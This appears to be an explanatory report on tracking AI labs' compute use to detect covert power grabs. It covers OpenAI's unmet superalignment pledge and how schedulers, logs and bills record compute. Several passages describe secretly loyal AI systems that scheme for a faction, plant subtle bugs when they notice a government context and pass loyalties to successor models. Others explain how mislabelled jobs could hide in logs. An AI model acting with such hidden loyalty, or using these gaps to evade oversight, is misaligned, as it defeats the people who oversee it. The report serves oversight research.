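# Compute allocations that diverge from stated priorities as a warning sign at AI labs

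## Why would anyone watch where an AI lab's compute goes?

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that companies use to train, test and run AI models. The companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called AI labs. They rarely have as much compute as their researchers and customers want, so their leaders have to keep choosing which projects get it first. Those choices don't always match the priorities the leaders state in public. Often the reason will be ordinary, such as a product selling better than expected or a line of research failing to produce results. But a mismatch could also mean that leaders are hiding something from employees, the board or the public, at worst an attempt to use AI to seize power. Watching where compute goes is one possible way to detect this.

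### What compute is and how people measure it

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides an AI model's life into development, when engineers design the model, train it on large amounts of data and refine it, and deployment, when many copies of the finished model run at once. Training compute is what a lab uses to create or modify a model, and inference compute is what it uses to run one. Every chatbot answer uses a little inference compute, and so does every hour that an AI agent spends writing code inside the lab.

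The final training run, which produces the released model, is only part of the cost of development. Labs also pay for experiments, data generation and failed runs, and all of this together makes up research compute. Research compute can be the larger part of a lab's compute spending. At Anthropic, research and development took most of the $8.9 billion spent on compute in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

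The basic unit is the GPU-hour, one AI chip used for one hour. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that Nvidia sells and much of the industry uses.) A job that occupies 1,000 chips for four days uses 96,000 GPU-hours. Since some chips are much faster than others, analysts often convert counts of different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same output. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

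Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had around 20 million H100-equivalents of AI compute in May 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, though both figures are uncertain by hundreds of thousands of chips. The research group also estimates that one million is enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023. A project that would have absorbed much of a leading lab's effort a few years ago now takes up only a few percent of its chips, so a secret project of that size might go unnoticed.

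### Why one use displaces another

Scarcity gives people a reason to watch where compute goes. A hidden project would deprive nobody if chips were sitting idle, but when every team is waiting for them, an unknown job running on a thousand chips is using capacity that somebody else asked for.

Compute is scarce enough that teams at AI labs have to queue for it. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing describes the market for compute as "intensely competitive", and compute was the company's largest operating expense in the second quarter of 2026, at $5.6 billion against revenue of $11.6 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has called allocating GPUs "pain and suffering" (Goldman, 2026, *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs*). Goldman's article found the same shortage at Nvidia, which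 designs the chips. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research there, told Goldman that his teams' main complaint is that they want more GPUs, and that his chief executive sometimes tells him the chips he wants are already sold.

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the trade-off between using compute for customers and using it for research. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's paying customers ran into usage limits and outages while the company also needed compute to train its next models, and it scheduled training around peak hours.

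New AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. But demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026). However, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cites brokers who said that some startups had rented more than they could use. A company with spare capacity could host a project without taking compute from anyone else, so there would be less pressure to ask questions about it.

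### The worry about covert power

The fullest statement of the fear is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-run effects of AI. It starts from the premise that seizing power has always taken many people. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the state running, and any of them can refuse or reveal the plan. AI systems that outperform top human experts in fields such as weapons development, hacking and strategic planning could do that work instead. Forethought stressed in April 2025 that such systems would have to be far more advanced than those that existed then. The paper names three risk factors.

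One concern is an AI workforce loyal to an institution's leaders, and this loyalty need not be hidden. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a lab replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. Some staff want the system to observe ethical limits as well, but management says these would harm productivity. The system will therefore carry out unethical orders as long as they are legal, which could include orders to tamper with the next model.

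Another is secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or group while appearing to serve everyone. Forethought compares it to a human spy. A chief executive could tell the lab's AI workers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, that generation could do the same to its successors, and later generations might eventually run military equipment. The essay *Secretly loyal AIs* uses the term more narrowly, for a system that schemes on someone's behalf and adapts to its surroundings, for example by slipping subtle bugs into its work when it notices that it is inside a government. The essay excludes models that go wrong by accident, favour someone openly, or merely drop their restrictions when given a password.

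The last risk factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities, which compute directly affects. Labs have good reasons to restrict their most dangerous models. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos model because of cybersecurity risks and let a coalition use a preview version for defence, as Goldman reported. Such restrictions are ordinary caution and don't reveal a lab's motives. But Forethought worries that executives could exempt themselves from restrictions that bind everyone else. It also says that senior figures have a good deal of influence over compute allocation and could steer more compute to their own projects. Even if many people have nominally equal access to a model, the few with enough inference compute to get the best out of it would still have an advantage.

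These dangers make each other worse. For example, someone with exclusive use of the best AI researchers, human or artificial, could give an AI system a secret loyalty that no outside auditor has the skill to find.

Forethought therefore recommends that labs disclose who is using AI systems, for what, and with how much compute, so that others can notice illegitimate use and step in. For sensitive work, including AI research itself, a trusted group should get the details and the public should get a redacted version. Forethought wants that group to include a significant number of the lab's own employees, officials in the executive, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies. Independent auditors should be able to check both the information and the redactions. In an appendix, Forethought also recommends that internal projects using a lot of compute require sign-off from more people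 and a deeper review, because they carry a greater risk of producing secret loyalties that others cannot detect. No single team or small group of executives should have much more compute for AI research than anyone else.

These arguments rest on hypothetical scenarios. As far as anyone knows, nobody has attempted such a coup, so there is no past case to show whether compute figures would expose one. Forethought also treats compute transparency as one of many safeguards, and concedes that a determined leader could remove a good number of them.

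### The argument, premise by premise

Put as an argument, the case for treating compute as a sign runs like this:

1. A covert plan to take power with AI needs AI work. Somebody has to train or modify a model, or run capable models for a long time on strategy, hacking or weapons design.
2. That work needs compute, and enough of it to notice. A later section estimates the amount and asks whether it would stand out.
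3. Labs count their compute. Later sections examine how they do it and what would make the records hard to falsify.
4. Somebody outside the plan sees the count and can tell a hidden project from an ordinary one. Later sections take up what employees can see, and which innocent explanations fit the same figures.

If all four hold, the count may expose the plan.

The opening premise is probably a little too strong. A leader with political ambitions might use models that the lab already runs for everyone, buy compute elsewhere under another name, or rely on traditional means such as money and allies. A safer claim is that the plans Forethought describes would benefit greatly from AI work at the lab, because the best models are there and a loyalty in one model could spread to later generations.

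The claim about size looks weaker. A loyalty slipped into a training run that the lab was going to carry out anyway might need almost no extra compute. Sastry and colleagues argue more generally that oversight through compute suits large-scale AI, and that small-scale uses that could still be dangerous, such as specialised military systems, probably need other methods. Forethought's appendix, by contrast, links the loyalties that are hardest to detect to heavy use of compute. Both could be right, in which case compute would be a reasonable warning sign for ambitious projects but a poor one for small, clever ones.

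The firmest part of the case for watching compute is that labs keep track of it. Sastry and colleagues point out that people can copy data, algorithms and trained models freely, whereas chips are physical objects in large buildings that draw a great deal of power. A chip busy with one job is unavailable for another, so someone has to decide who gets it. *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes how the institute's software allocates chips using time budgets and fair shares, which requires tracking their use. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent most of their compute from cloud companies, so a second firm has its own record of the total. Anthropic's prospectus lists this as a business risk, because suppliers who are also competitors may "gain insight" into its compute needs.

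Total compute use doesn't show what the compute was used for. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company keep a database of everything it runs, recording each job's GPU-hours and details such as the user, the model and the type of work. The GPU-hours can be metered, but someone has to judge the type of work, and that person can be mistaken or lie.

### Shortfall, unexplained use and mislabelled use

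A lab's compute can diverge from its stated priorities in several ways, and they are very different as evidence. The examples here are invented.

A shortfall occurs when a declared priority gets less compute than the lab promised. Suppose a lab announces that 10 percent of its research compute will go to defences against engineered pandemics, but a year later that work has received 3 percent.

Compute use is unexplained when the people who should know what it is for cannot say. Suppose a job runs under a code name on 4,000 chips for six weeks, using about four million GPU-hours. The head of research assumes it belongs to the security team, the security team assumes it belongs to the product side, and the only person named on the reservation is an executive's assistant.

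Compute use is mislabelled when the compute account, the lab's record of who used how much and for what, states the wrong purpose. For example, an engineer might open the job files for half a million GPU-hours listed as safety testing and find that they were used to train a model to write advertisements.

Shortfalls are the best-documented kind of divergence because there is a public promise to measure against, and the team that was promised compute knows what it received without seeing anyone else's figures and has a motive to complain. The leading case is OpenAI's superalignment team, which was set up to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. A half-dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never got the 20 percent of compute OpenAI had promised. A shortfall like that is evidence of a broken promise, but it doesn't show where the compute went instead.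 The most likely destinations are products and ordinary research, which no leader needs to hide.

Unexplained use bears more directly on a covert plan because somebody did consume the compute. A concealed project has to run somewhere, and its owners cannot give its real purpose to the people who would normally be told. Unexplained use is also much harder to document from outside. There is no public promise to compare it with, no team has lost compute it was promised, and the few people who notice an odd reservation may assume it is for a product launch they have not heard about. Competent plotters would enter a plausible purpose instead of leaving it blank, which would turn unexplained use into mislabelled use that only someone able to inspect the jobs could catch.

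## What became of the 20 percent of compute OpenAI promised to superalignment?

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a superalignment team led by its co-founder and chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. Labs then mostly taught models to behave well by having people rate their answers, and OpenAI expected this to fail once the answers became too difficult for people to judge. It promised the team 20 percent of the company's compute and aimed to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI smarter than people within four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

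### The wording of the pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) states the promise in two ways. OpenAI first wrote that it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", which reads as a promise to the team. Later in the post, it dedicated the same compute, "over the next four years", to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the new team its main research bet on that problem but expected many other teams to contribute, so under this version the team's share of the compute could be large or small.

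Leike explained the terms in two podcast interviews that summer. He told Filan (2023), in *24 – Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that the compute was going "to this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence", apparently correcting himself mid-sentence. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he told Wiblin that "secured" meant all the compute OpenAI had access to at the time plus all it had ordered. Wiblin remarked that the team must have about the most compute per person anywhere. Leike said this was the wrong way to think about it, because his team might develop a method and another team, better at running things at scale, might then use much of the compute on it.

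He wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). He told Wiblin that it was much more than a threefold increase on what OpenAI had been putting into alignment, and that he was fairly confident of getting more if the 20 percent ran out and he had a good plan for using the extra compute.

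One of Wiblin's listeners had already pointed out that labs keep buying chips, so 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 might be a small part of what it would own a few years later. Leike didn't deny this, but replied that people should compare the pledge with earlier spending on alignment instead of with spending on making models more capable. The announcement gave no figure in chips or dollars, no schedule for the four years and no way for anyone to check whether OpenAI kept the pledge.

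### Refused requests

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), Fortune's report on the shortfall, is the main source for what happened next. Its sources said that the team's regular budget, which OpenAI reset every quarter, was always far below the promised share, and that executives routinely refused the team's requests for extra GPUs between budgets. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, usually delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

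In December 2023, the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for humans supervising a superintelligence. But one of Kahn's sources said the team's more ambitious ideas failed for lack of compute.

The sources disagreed about when the team's problems with compute began. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, with Sutskever voting in favour. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five sources said the problems got worse after this, and some said Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough standing to win arguments over compute. Another source disputed this and said the problems had been there from the start.

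The likely cause depends on when the shortage began. If the team began running short of compute only after November, the most likely explanation is office politics, with the team losing its patron and then its priority for compute. If it was short from its first months, while Sutskever was still chief scientist and on the board, OpenAI may never have budgeted for the pledge. Both could be partly true, since an existing shortage could have worsened after November.

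### The resignations of May 2024

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in mid-May 2024. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AI that was safe and beneficial. Leike was much harsher. He wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the leadership about its core priorities for quite some time (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). In the same thread, he wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that the research was becoming harder and harder to do (CNN, 2024). He didn't mention the 20 percent or give any other number.

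OpenAI disbanded the superalignment team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other posts. The company told Axios that it had begun integrating superalignment more deeply into its other research "weeks ago" (*OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). If so, the reorganisation began before the team's leaders announced they were leaving.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and described a different approach to safety work, based on rigorous testing of the models the company was building, with a tight feedback loop. Kahn took this to mean much less emphasis on theoretical methods for controlling future systems. One can disagree with this approach and still accept that they believed in it. Leaders who come to prefer testing to long-range research will give the long-range researchers fewer chips, without hiding anything.

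Kahn's report came out on 21 May, ten and a half months after the pledge. Until then, no outsider could have known how far the team's compute fell short of what was promised. People who later spoke on the record gave accounts consistent with the report. William Saunders, a former member of the team, said in written testimony to a Senate hearing in September that its leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed" (Saunders 2024), but he gave no figures either.

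### One or two percent

Four people who had worked on the superalignment team or closely with it told the New Yorker that the team's actual resources came to between 1 and 2 percent of OpenAI's compute. The magazine published the figure in April 2026, in an article about Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The article valued the promised 20 percent at potentially more than a billion dollars. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quoted the passages in *OpenAI #16* (2026).

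A researcher on the team added that most of this compute was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". If the four people were counting chips, the shortfall could be worse than the percentage suggests. For example, if an old chip did a third of the work of a new one, and the team had only old chips while the rest of the company had only new ones, 2 percent of the chips would provide about 0.7 percent of the computing power.

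According to the article, the researchers believed OpenAI was saving the better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this. In Mowshowitz's quotation, the denial follows the claim about hardware, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI also disputes the 1 to 2 percent figure. The article also reports that Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike told the magazine the superalignment announcement had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

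Kahn's six sources and the New Yorker's four probably include some of the same people, and may overlap a good deal, because the team had only about 25 members at the end. Most of the sources are anonymous and had reason to be angry. But their accounts are consistent across two years and two publications, and Leike and Saunders complained about resources under their own names. Mowshowitz, a fierce critic of OpenAI, headed his section on this "Superalignment Was Always Fake", but he also thought the article was written in a style that makes things look suspicious. The claim that the team got far less than 20 percent seems about as well established as it can be without internal documents. The exact share is less certain, and the exchange with Murati is less certain still.

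The evidence doesn't settle whether OpenAI meant the promise when it made it. In the comments under *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a running record of that week's events, some readers thought the pledge had been for show from the beginning. Another thought it more likely that OpenAI contained groups with different aims, and that the group most worried about safety had won the pledge in a negotiation and then lost its influence. A struggle between groups is enough to explain what happened, but Murati's reported remark somewhat supports the first view, since a promise that executives never thought realistic looks more like one made for show.

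### How OpenAI has restated the pledge

Two months after Kahn's report, five U.S. senators (2024) wrote to Altman. They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research. If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what the actual percentage was. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, NDTV reported. The senators had asked for the actual percentage only if OpenAI did not plan to keep the commitment, so the company did not have to give one.

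Kwon also wrote that OpenAI had always meant the commitment for safety work across the company, not for one team. Altman posted on 1 August that OpenAI had said the previous July that it would allocate "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company" (quoted in Dataconomy, 2024).

OpenAI is right that the 2023 announcement committed the compute to a problem, with many teams contributing. Leike said so at the time, when he had no shortfall to excuse. But the problem was superintelligence alignment, which is much narrower than safety. In the same announcement, OpenAI described its work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on misuse, bias and disinformation, as additional to the new effort. Leike told Filan that aligning OpenAI's existing products already involved probably more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds. If all of that work counts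 toward the pledge, OpenAI could meet much of it with work it was going to do anyway.

Altman's post also leaves out the words "secured to date". Read literally, it describes a bigger promise than the original, a fifth of all OpenAI's compute instead of a fifth of what it had in July 2023. He probably didn't intend this, but it shows how easily the terms shift when nobody has fixed them. (A more recent 20 percent, in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, is the cost of a monitoring system and has nothing to do with the pledge.)

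### What 20 percent could mean

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. The figure might have meant 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and the bulk of the compute in the fourth. These are very different promises, as a worked example shows.

Suppose that OpenAI's total compute triples every July from 2024. A fixed block of chips equal to 20 percent of the compute it had secured in July 2023 would then make up 20 percent of the total in the first year, 6.7 percent in the second, 2.2 percent in the third and 0.7 percent in the fourth. Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019. At that rate, the shares would be 20, 8, 3.2 and 1.3 percent.

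The table shows the units of work due each year under each version of the promise, with the share of OpenAI's total for that year in brackets. The top row shows the version many people seem to have heard, a fifth of whatever compute OpenAI has at the time.

| Version of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of current compute | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 |
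| 20% of the 2023 stock each year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 |
| 5% of the 2023 stock each year | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 |
| Back-loaded | 2 (2%) | 2 (0.7%) | 2 (0.2%) | 14 (0.5%) | 20 |

The most generous version of the pledge would provide forty times as much compute as the least generous, and a company could describe any version as 20 percent.

If the pledge meant 20 percent in the first year, whether of current compute or of the 2023 stock, then by the simple figures in the table, the reported 1 to 2 percent was at most a tenth of what the team was promised. OpenAI would still have broken the promise after allowing for growth during the year.

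Growth in OpenAI's compute does make it less clear whether the company fell short of the 5 percent version of the promise. The New Yorker's figure is a share of the company's compute, presumably at the time, and a lab growing steadily towards three times its size would have reached about 250 units by May 2024. Two percent of that is 5 units a year, the promised rate. But the total was lower in the earlier months and averaged about 164 units over the team's ten months. Two percent of 164 is 3.3, so the team would still have received at most two thirds of what it was due, and only a third if its share was 1 percent.

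Under the back-loaded version of the promise, a first-year share of 1 or 2 percent fits the schedule and is not a breach. There was also a respectable technical reason to save the compute for later. Leike told Wiblin that none of the existing methods was really ready to run at scale, and he told Filan that he hoped to know after two years which techniques worked and to have mostly finished an automated alignment researcher after three. Running many copies of that researcher would have needed the most compute.

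Still, it's hard to believe that OpenAI was following such a plan. Nobody told the team about it, although the team would have needed to know to plan its research. Leike talked in August 2023 as if he could get more than the 20 percent by asking, but within months executives were turning down requests that, even if granted, would have left the team well below 20 percent. And if Murati did call the commitment unrealistic, she did not think OpenAI was on schedule to meet it.

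Under Leike's definition of "secured," the more compute OpenAI had on order in July 2023, the further short the team was. If those orders covered a full year of growth, the secured stock was 300 units rather than 100, and a fifth of it was 60. That block would have been 20 percent of OpenAI's total in July 2024, when the fixed block in the table had fallen to 6.7 percent.

All these comparisons are between the pledge and what one team received, so OpenAI can answer that other teams were also working on superintelligence alignment. Published accounts don't identify any other team that used the missing compute for this, but only the company's own records could rule it out.

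The four years run until July 2027, so on the loosest readings OpenAI can still keep its promise. It would owe 20 units in total. Even if it had delivered nothing so far, it could deliver them all in the last year with about 0.7 percent of its compute, far less than the 20 percent the promise seemed to mean.

### What the team could prove, and what it could say

The team knew it was short of compute because it could see its own budget and executives refused its requests. But to prove that OpenAI had broken its promise, the team would have needed an agreed total from which to calculate the 20 percent, a schedule for delivering it, and a definition of what counted toward it. OpenAI had supplied none of these, so an executive could answer that the rest was coming later or that another team had it. A later section covers how a lab could word a pledge to rule out such answers.

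Members of the team also had strong reasons to keep quiet. Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both. Vested equity, the stake in the company that employees have already earned, can be worth more than years of salary at a fast-growing lab. OpenAI had been requiring people who left to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused would lose their vested equity, and OpenAI could take it back from anyone who signed and then criticised the company or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist who had seen the agreement, reported that the ban lasted for life.

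Altman apologised after Piper's reporting came out. He said that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that the company was already changing its paperwork. The threat of losing equity could still have silenced people who signed, even though OpenAI never carried it out. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to OpenAI that he feared its agreements were stopping employees from making legally protected disclosures to regulators. In its reply to the five senators, OpenAI promised not to enforce non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other.

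The public did not learn of the shortfall for ten months, although the affected team had a famous leader, a public promise to cite and good reason to complain. It became known only when that leader resigned. Nothing in the accounts suggests that the missing compute went to a secret project.

A former researcher told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term safety of advanced AI had left by late August 2024. Those who left included many of the people best placed to compare later compute allocations with the pledge.

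## How do AI labs divide up compute and keep count of it?

### Who decides

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described in 2025 how the company divides its compute. Top executives decide how much goes to research and how much to products. The heads of research divide the research part, and a small team moves chips between projects. Between quarterly budgets, a researcher with a new project can ask for extra GPUs, which Kahn says the company calls "flex" compute. Executives repeatedly refused the superalignment team's requests for flex compute.

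Allocating compute hasn't become easier. In 2026, Brockman told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that OpenAI wouldn't have enough compute even for its top two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that carries out hard tasks. The company had just dropped video generation, though the research behind its Sora video models continued as robotics work. In Key Context's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said that compute allocation was the subject of OpenAI's "most intense internal conversations".

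The process may also be fairly informal. In an undated job advert, OpenAI sought a *Strategic Compute Capacity Planning Lead* to set up regular executive reviews of allocation and turn capacity planning from "an ad hoc process" into a repeatable one. The advert may exaggerate what was missing, but if planning really was ad hoc, some past allocations may have no written reason to check.

Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, gave a fuller account in an interview transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment*. Anthropic divides its compute between developing models, letting employees use the models in their own work, and serving customers. The company won't cut compute for model development below a minimum level, even if customers get worse service. Each team explains what it would do with the remaining compute, and people at the meeting weigh the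 likely return. Rao said the company can change the split at fairly short notice. Anthropic has also advertised for an engineer to design a process for approving requests for extra capacity and to investigate those requests (Anthropic's *Capacity Engineer, Compute*).

Google allocates capacity years in advance among research teams, products and cloud customers, but priorities can shift with little notice, according to a CNBC report summarised by The Decoder. One manager at Google DeepMind is responsible for defining the compute needs of the Gemini models, the lab and Google, according to CSaP's *Hoi Lam*.

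Google's researchers once had much more say in how compute was divided. At Google Brain, which merged with DeepMind in 2023, each researcher received credits to buy chips in an internal market, where prices rose and fell with demand. The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026) describes this market and what came after it. Google still has a pool of compute for individual researchers, but it shrinks when the company is training a large model. In 2024, one large training run led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter, and some people abandoned their work. Google also offered one researcher, Anna Goldie, more compute to persuade her to stay, a reason that wouldn't appear in a list of research priorities.

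Less is public about Meta. In January 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced Meta Compute, an initiative under the company's most senior executives to secure computing power (Fortune, 2026). According to SemiAnalysis, most of the added capacity goes to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's main AI lab, but neither source explains how the lab divides it.

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, senior people set the large shares of compute and can change them between planning rounds. A chief executive who wanted chips for an undisclosed project could probably get them without breaking any rule. Whether anyone could find out later depends on the lab's records of compute use.

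### One job, from request to log entry

Public descriptions of how clusters handle jobs either are old or come from outside the leading labs. OpenAI's engineers described their clusters in 2018 and 2021. In 2024, Meta's engineers described two research clusters with 24,000 chips between them. Shanghai AI Laboratory published a study of its logs from 2023. The software has surely changed since, but the basic steps probably haven't.

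Suppose a researcher wants 256 chips for three days to test a new way of filtering training data. She writes a short script that gives the number of chips, the time she needs and the command to run. She submits it to the scheduler, the program that decides which jobs run, where and when.

When a researcher submits a job, the scheduler first checks how much compute her team is entitled to. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) explains that each group at Meta had a maximum number of GPUs that depended on its project's allocation. A job's place in the queue depended on factors including that allocation and how long the job had been waiting. OpenAI's *Scaling Kubernetes to 7,500 nodes* (2021) describes a different system, in which a program reserved machines for each team from a list of allocations. When someone submitted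 a job, the program looked up the person's team and let the job onto that team's machines. Low-priority jobs could run on any team's machines, so teams could borrow each other's idle chips.

Once 256 chips are free, the scheduler assigns them all together, because the training job can't start with only some of them. On Meta's clusters, a higher-priority job could take the researcher's chips after her job had run for two hours, and no job could run for more than seven days. A six-week project would therefore appear in the log as at least six jobs, and people submitted about 11,600 jobs a day.

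When her job ends, the log has an entry for 256 chips over 72 hours, or 18,432 GPU-hours. According to *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), an entry in the Shanghai logs included the job's submission, start and end times, the resources requested, the folder the job ran in, and whether it completed, failed or was cancelled. A log can also include the user's account and perhaps a project label, if the lab asks for one.

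Some work never appears in the scheduler's log. OpenAI's *Scaling Kubernetes to 2,500 nodes* (2018) reports that the lab's largest jobs at the time ran directly on rented machines, outside the system that handled most experiments. A count based on that system's records would have missed the biggest users of compute. OpenAI now seems to have a more unified arrangement, since a later job advert, *Technical Program Manager, Compute Infrastructure*, describes one platform for both product workloads and research training. The Shanghai lab served its finished models from a separate cluster, so its development logs left out that use.

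### What the logs can prove

A scheduler log records which chips were assigned to which account and for how long, but not whether they were busy. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) monitored a GPU cluster for ten days and found that jobs needing several GPUs waited a median of two days to start, while the cluster used only 29 percent of its GPU computing capacity. Idle machines can also look occupied. OpenAI's 2021 cluster ran placeholder jobs on them so that the software wouldn't shut them down, and removed the placeholders when real work arrived.

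A lab needs separate hardware monitoring to find out whether its chips were busy. The Shanghai lab recorded GPU activity and power use every 15 seconds. Together, the scheduler log and the hardware data can show when chips were busy and under whose account. But the account holder may not be the person doing the work. Goldie said researchers at Google Brain used their teammates' credits while the teammates were asleep or on holiday.

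A job's purpose is much harder to establish. For *OmniPilot*, Balamurugan and Bush (2026) collected records of 500,000 jobs on a large Harvard cluster to learn how fast language models ran on different chips. They could identify only 903 jobs that appeared to use vLLM, a popular program for running such models. The records showed how heavily the GPUs were used and how each job ended, but not which model was running. The researchers chose not to read users' job scripts for privacy reasons.

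*Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system in which a language model reads a job's command and configuration files. In one example, it identified that a job was training a GPT model for 80,000 steps on the Pile, a large collection of text. These files are better evidence of what a job did than a project label, which is only what somebody typed, but they don't show why the job was run. A run that gave a model a secret loyalty might look like any other fine-tuning run on a dataset with an ordinary name.

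Labels can also mislead without any dishonesty. If OpenAI's robotics researchers kept the name Sora for their jobs, an outsider would probably take the work for video generation. A job's final status is also weak evidence of whether anything is wrong. In *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a cluster for developing language models, jobs that users had cancelled used most of the GPU time, and failed jobs used only 0.3 percent. It's often hard to know in advance how long to train a large model, so people stop the run when they have seen enough.

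The effort needed to check the jobs properly varies by cluster. In one of the two Shanghai clusters, pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model, made up 3.2 percent of jobs and 94 percent of GPU time, so someone reading the files for those few jobs would have covered nearly all the compute. The same study left some jobs unclassified, though. Meta's clusters had a much wider mix of work. Jobs using about 4,000 GPUs consumed only 12 percent of the GPU time there, so a reviewer would have had to check many smaller ones.

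### Bills and budgets

A lab that rents chips also has bills from its suppliers. Anthropic's *Senior Manager, Compute Accounting* describes a job that includes checking suppliers' statements, resolving discrepancies with cloud companies and dealing with outside auditors, for spending in the tens of billions of dollars. The lab's leaders can't easily alter a bill that the supplier writes, so it is probably the best evidence of how much compute the lab had. It is weaker evidence of how the lab used that compute, because labs reserve capacity in advance and may have to pay for it even when it sits idle. Google makes its own chips, so for its own machines the nearest equivalents are an inventory and an electricity bill.

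Accountants then divide the cost. Anthropic's *Compute Accountant* (2026) asks for someone to write the rules for which infrastructure costs count as cost of revenue (the cost of serving customers) and which count as operating expenses, such as research. These categories are so broad that a concealed project could be recorded under research and development, and the company's accounts could be accurate even if nobody outside the project had heard of it.

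The third record is the management budget, which shows what leaders intended each team to have. Another Anthropic job advert describes a role that includes forecasting spending on AI chips each month and explaining where actual spending differs from the plan. So somebody in finance is already supposed to ask why a team used more than expected. But they are asking about money, and may be satisfied with an answer like "the experiment took longer than we thought".

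Budgets also go out of date quickly. When Google paused research projects in 2024, any budget from before the pause would have shown compute that those projects never received. To tell an approved change from an unexplained one, a reviewer would need a dated record of each change and who approved it.

### Comparing the three

Meta's published figures allow a rough version of the comparison. Over 11 months, 24,000 chips could supply about 193 million GPU-hours. Kokolis and colleagues report that the two clusters were 83 and 85 percent utilised, which would give about 160 million GPU-hours. They put the total in their data at over 150 million. The two totals are consistent, but the rounding could hide a discrepancy of several million GPU-hours.

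A lab could count its compute much more precisely. In an invented example, a lab rents 10,000 chips for a 30-day month at $2.50 per GPU-hour. Its $18 million bill covers 7.2 million GPU-hours. The table compares the budget with the logs, which here include the serving system's records and the maintenance records.

| Use, in thousands of GPU-hours | Budget | Logs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 3,000 | 3,200 | +200 |
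| Training the next model | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Research experiments | 1,200 | 1,100 | −100 |
| Safety research | 500 | 200 | −300 |
| "Heron" | 0 | 200 | +200 |
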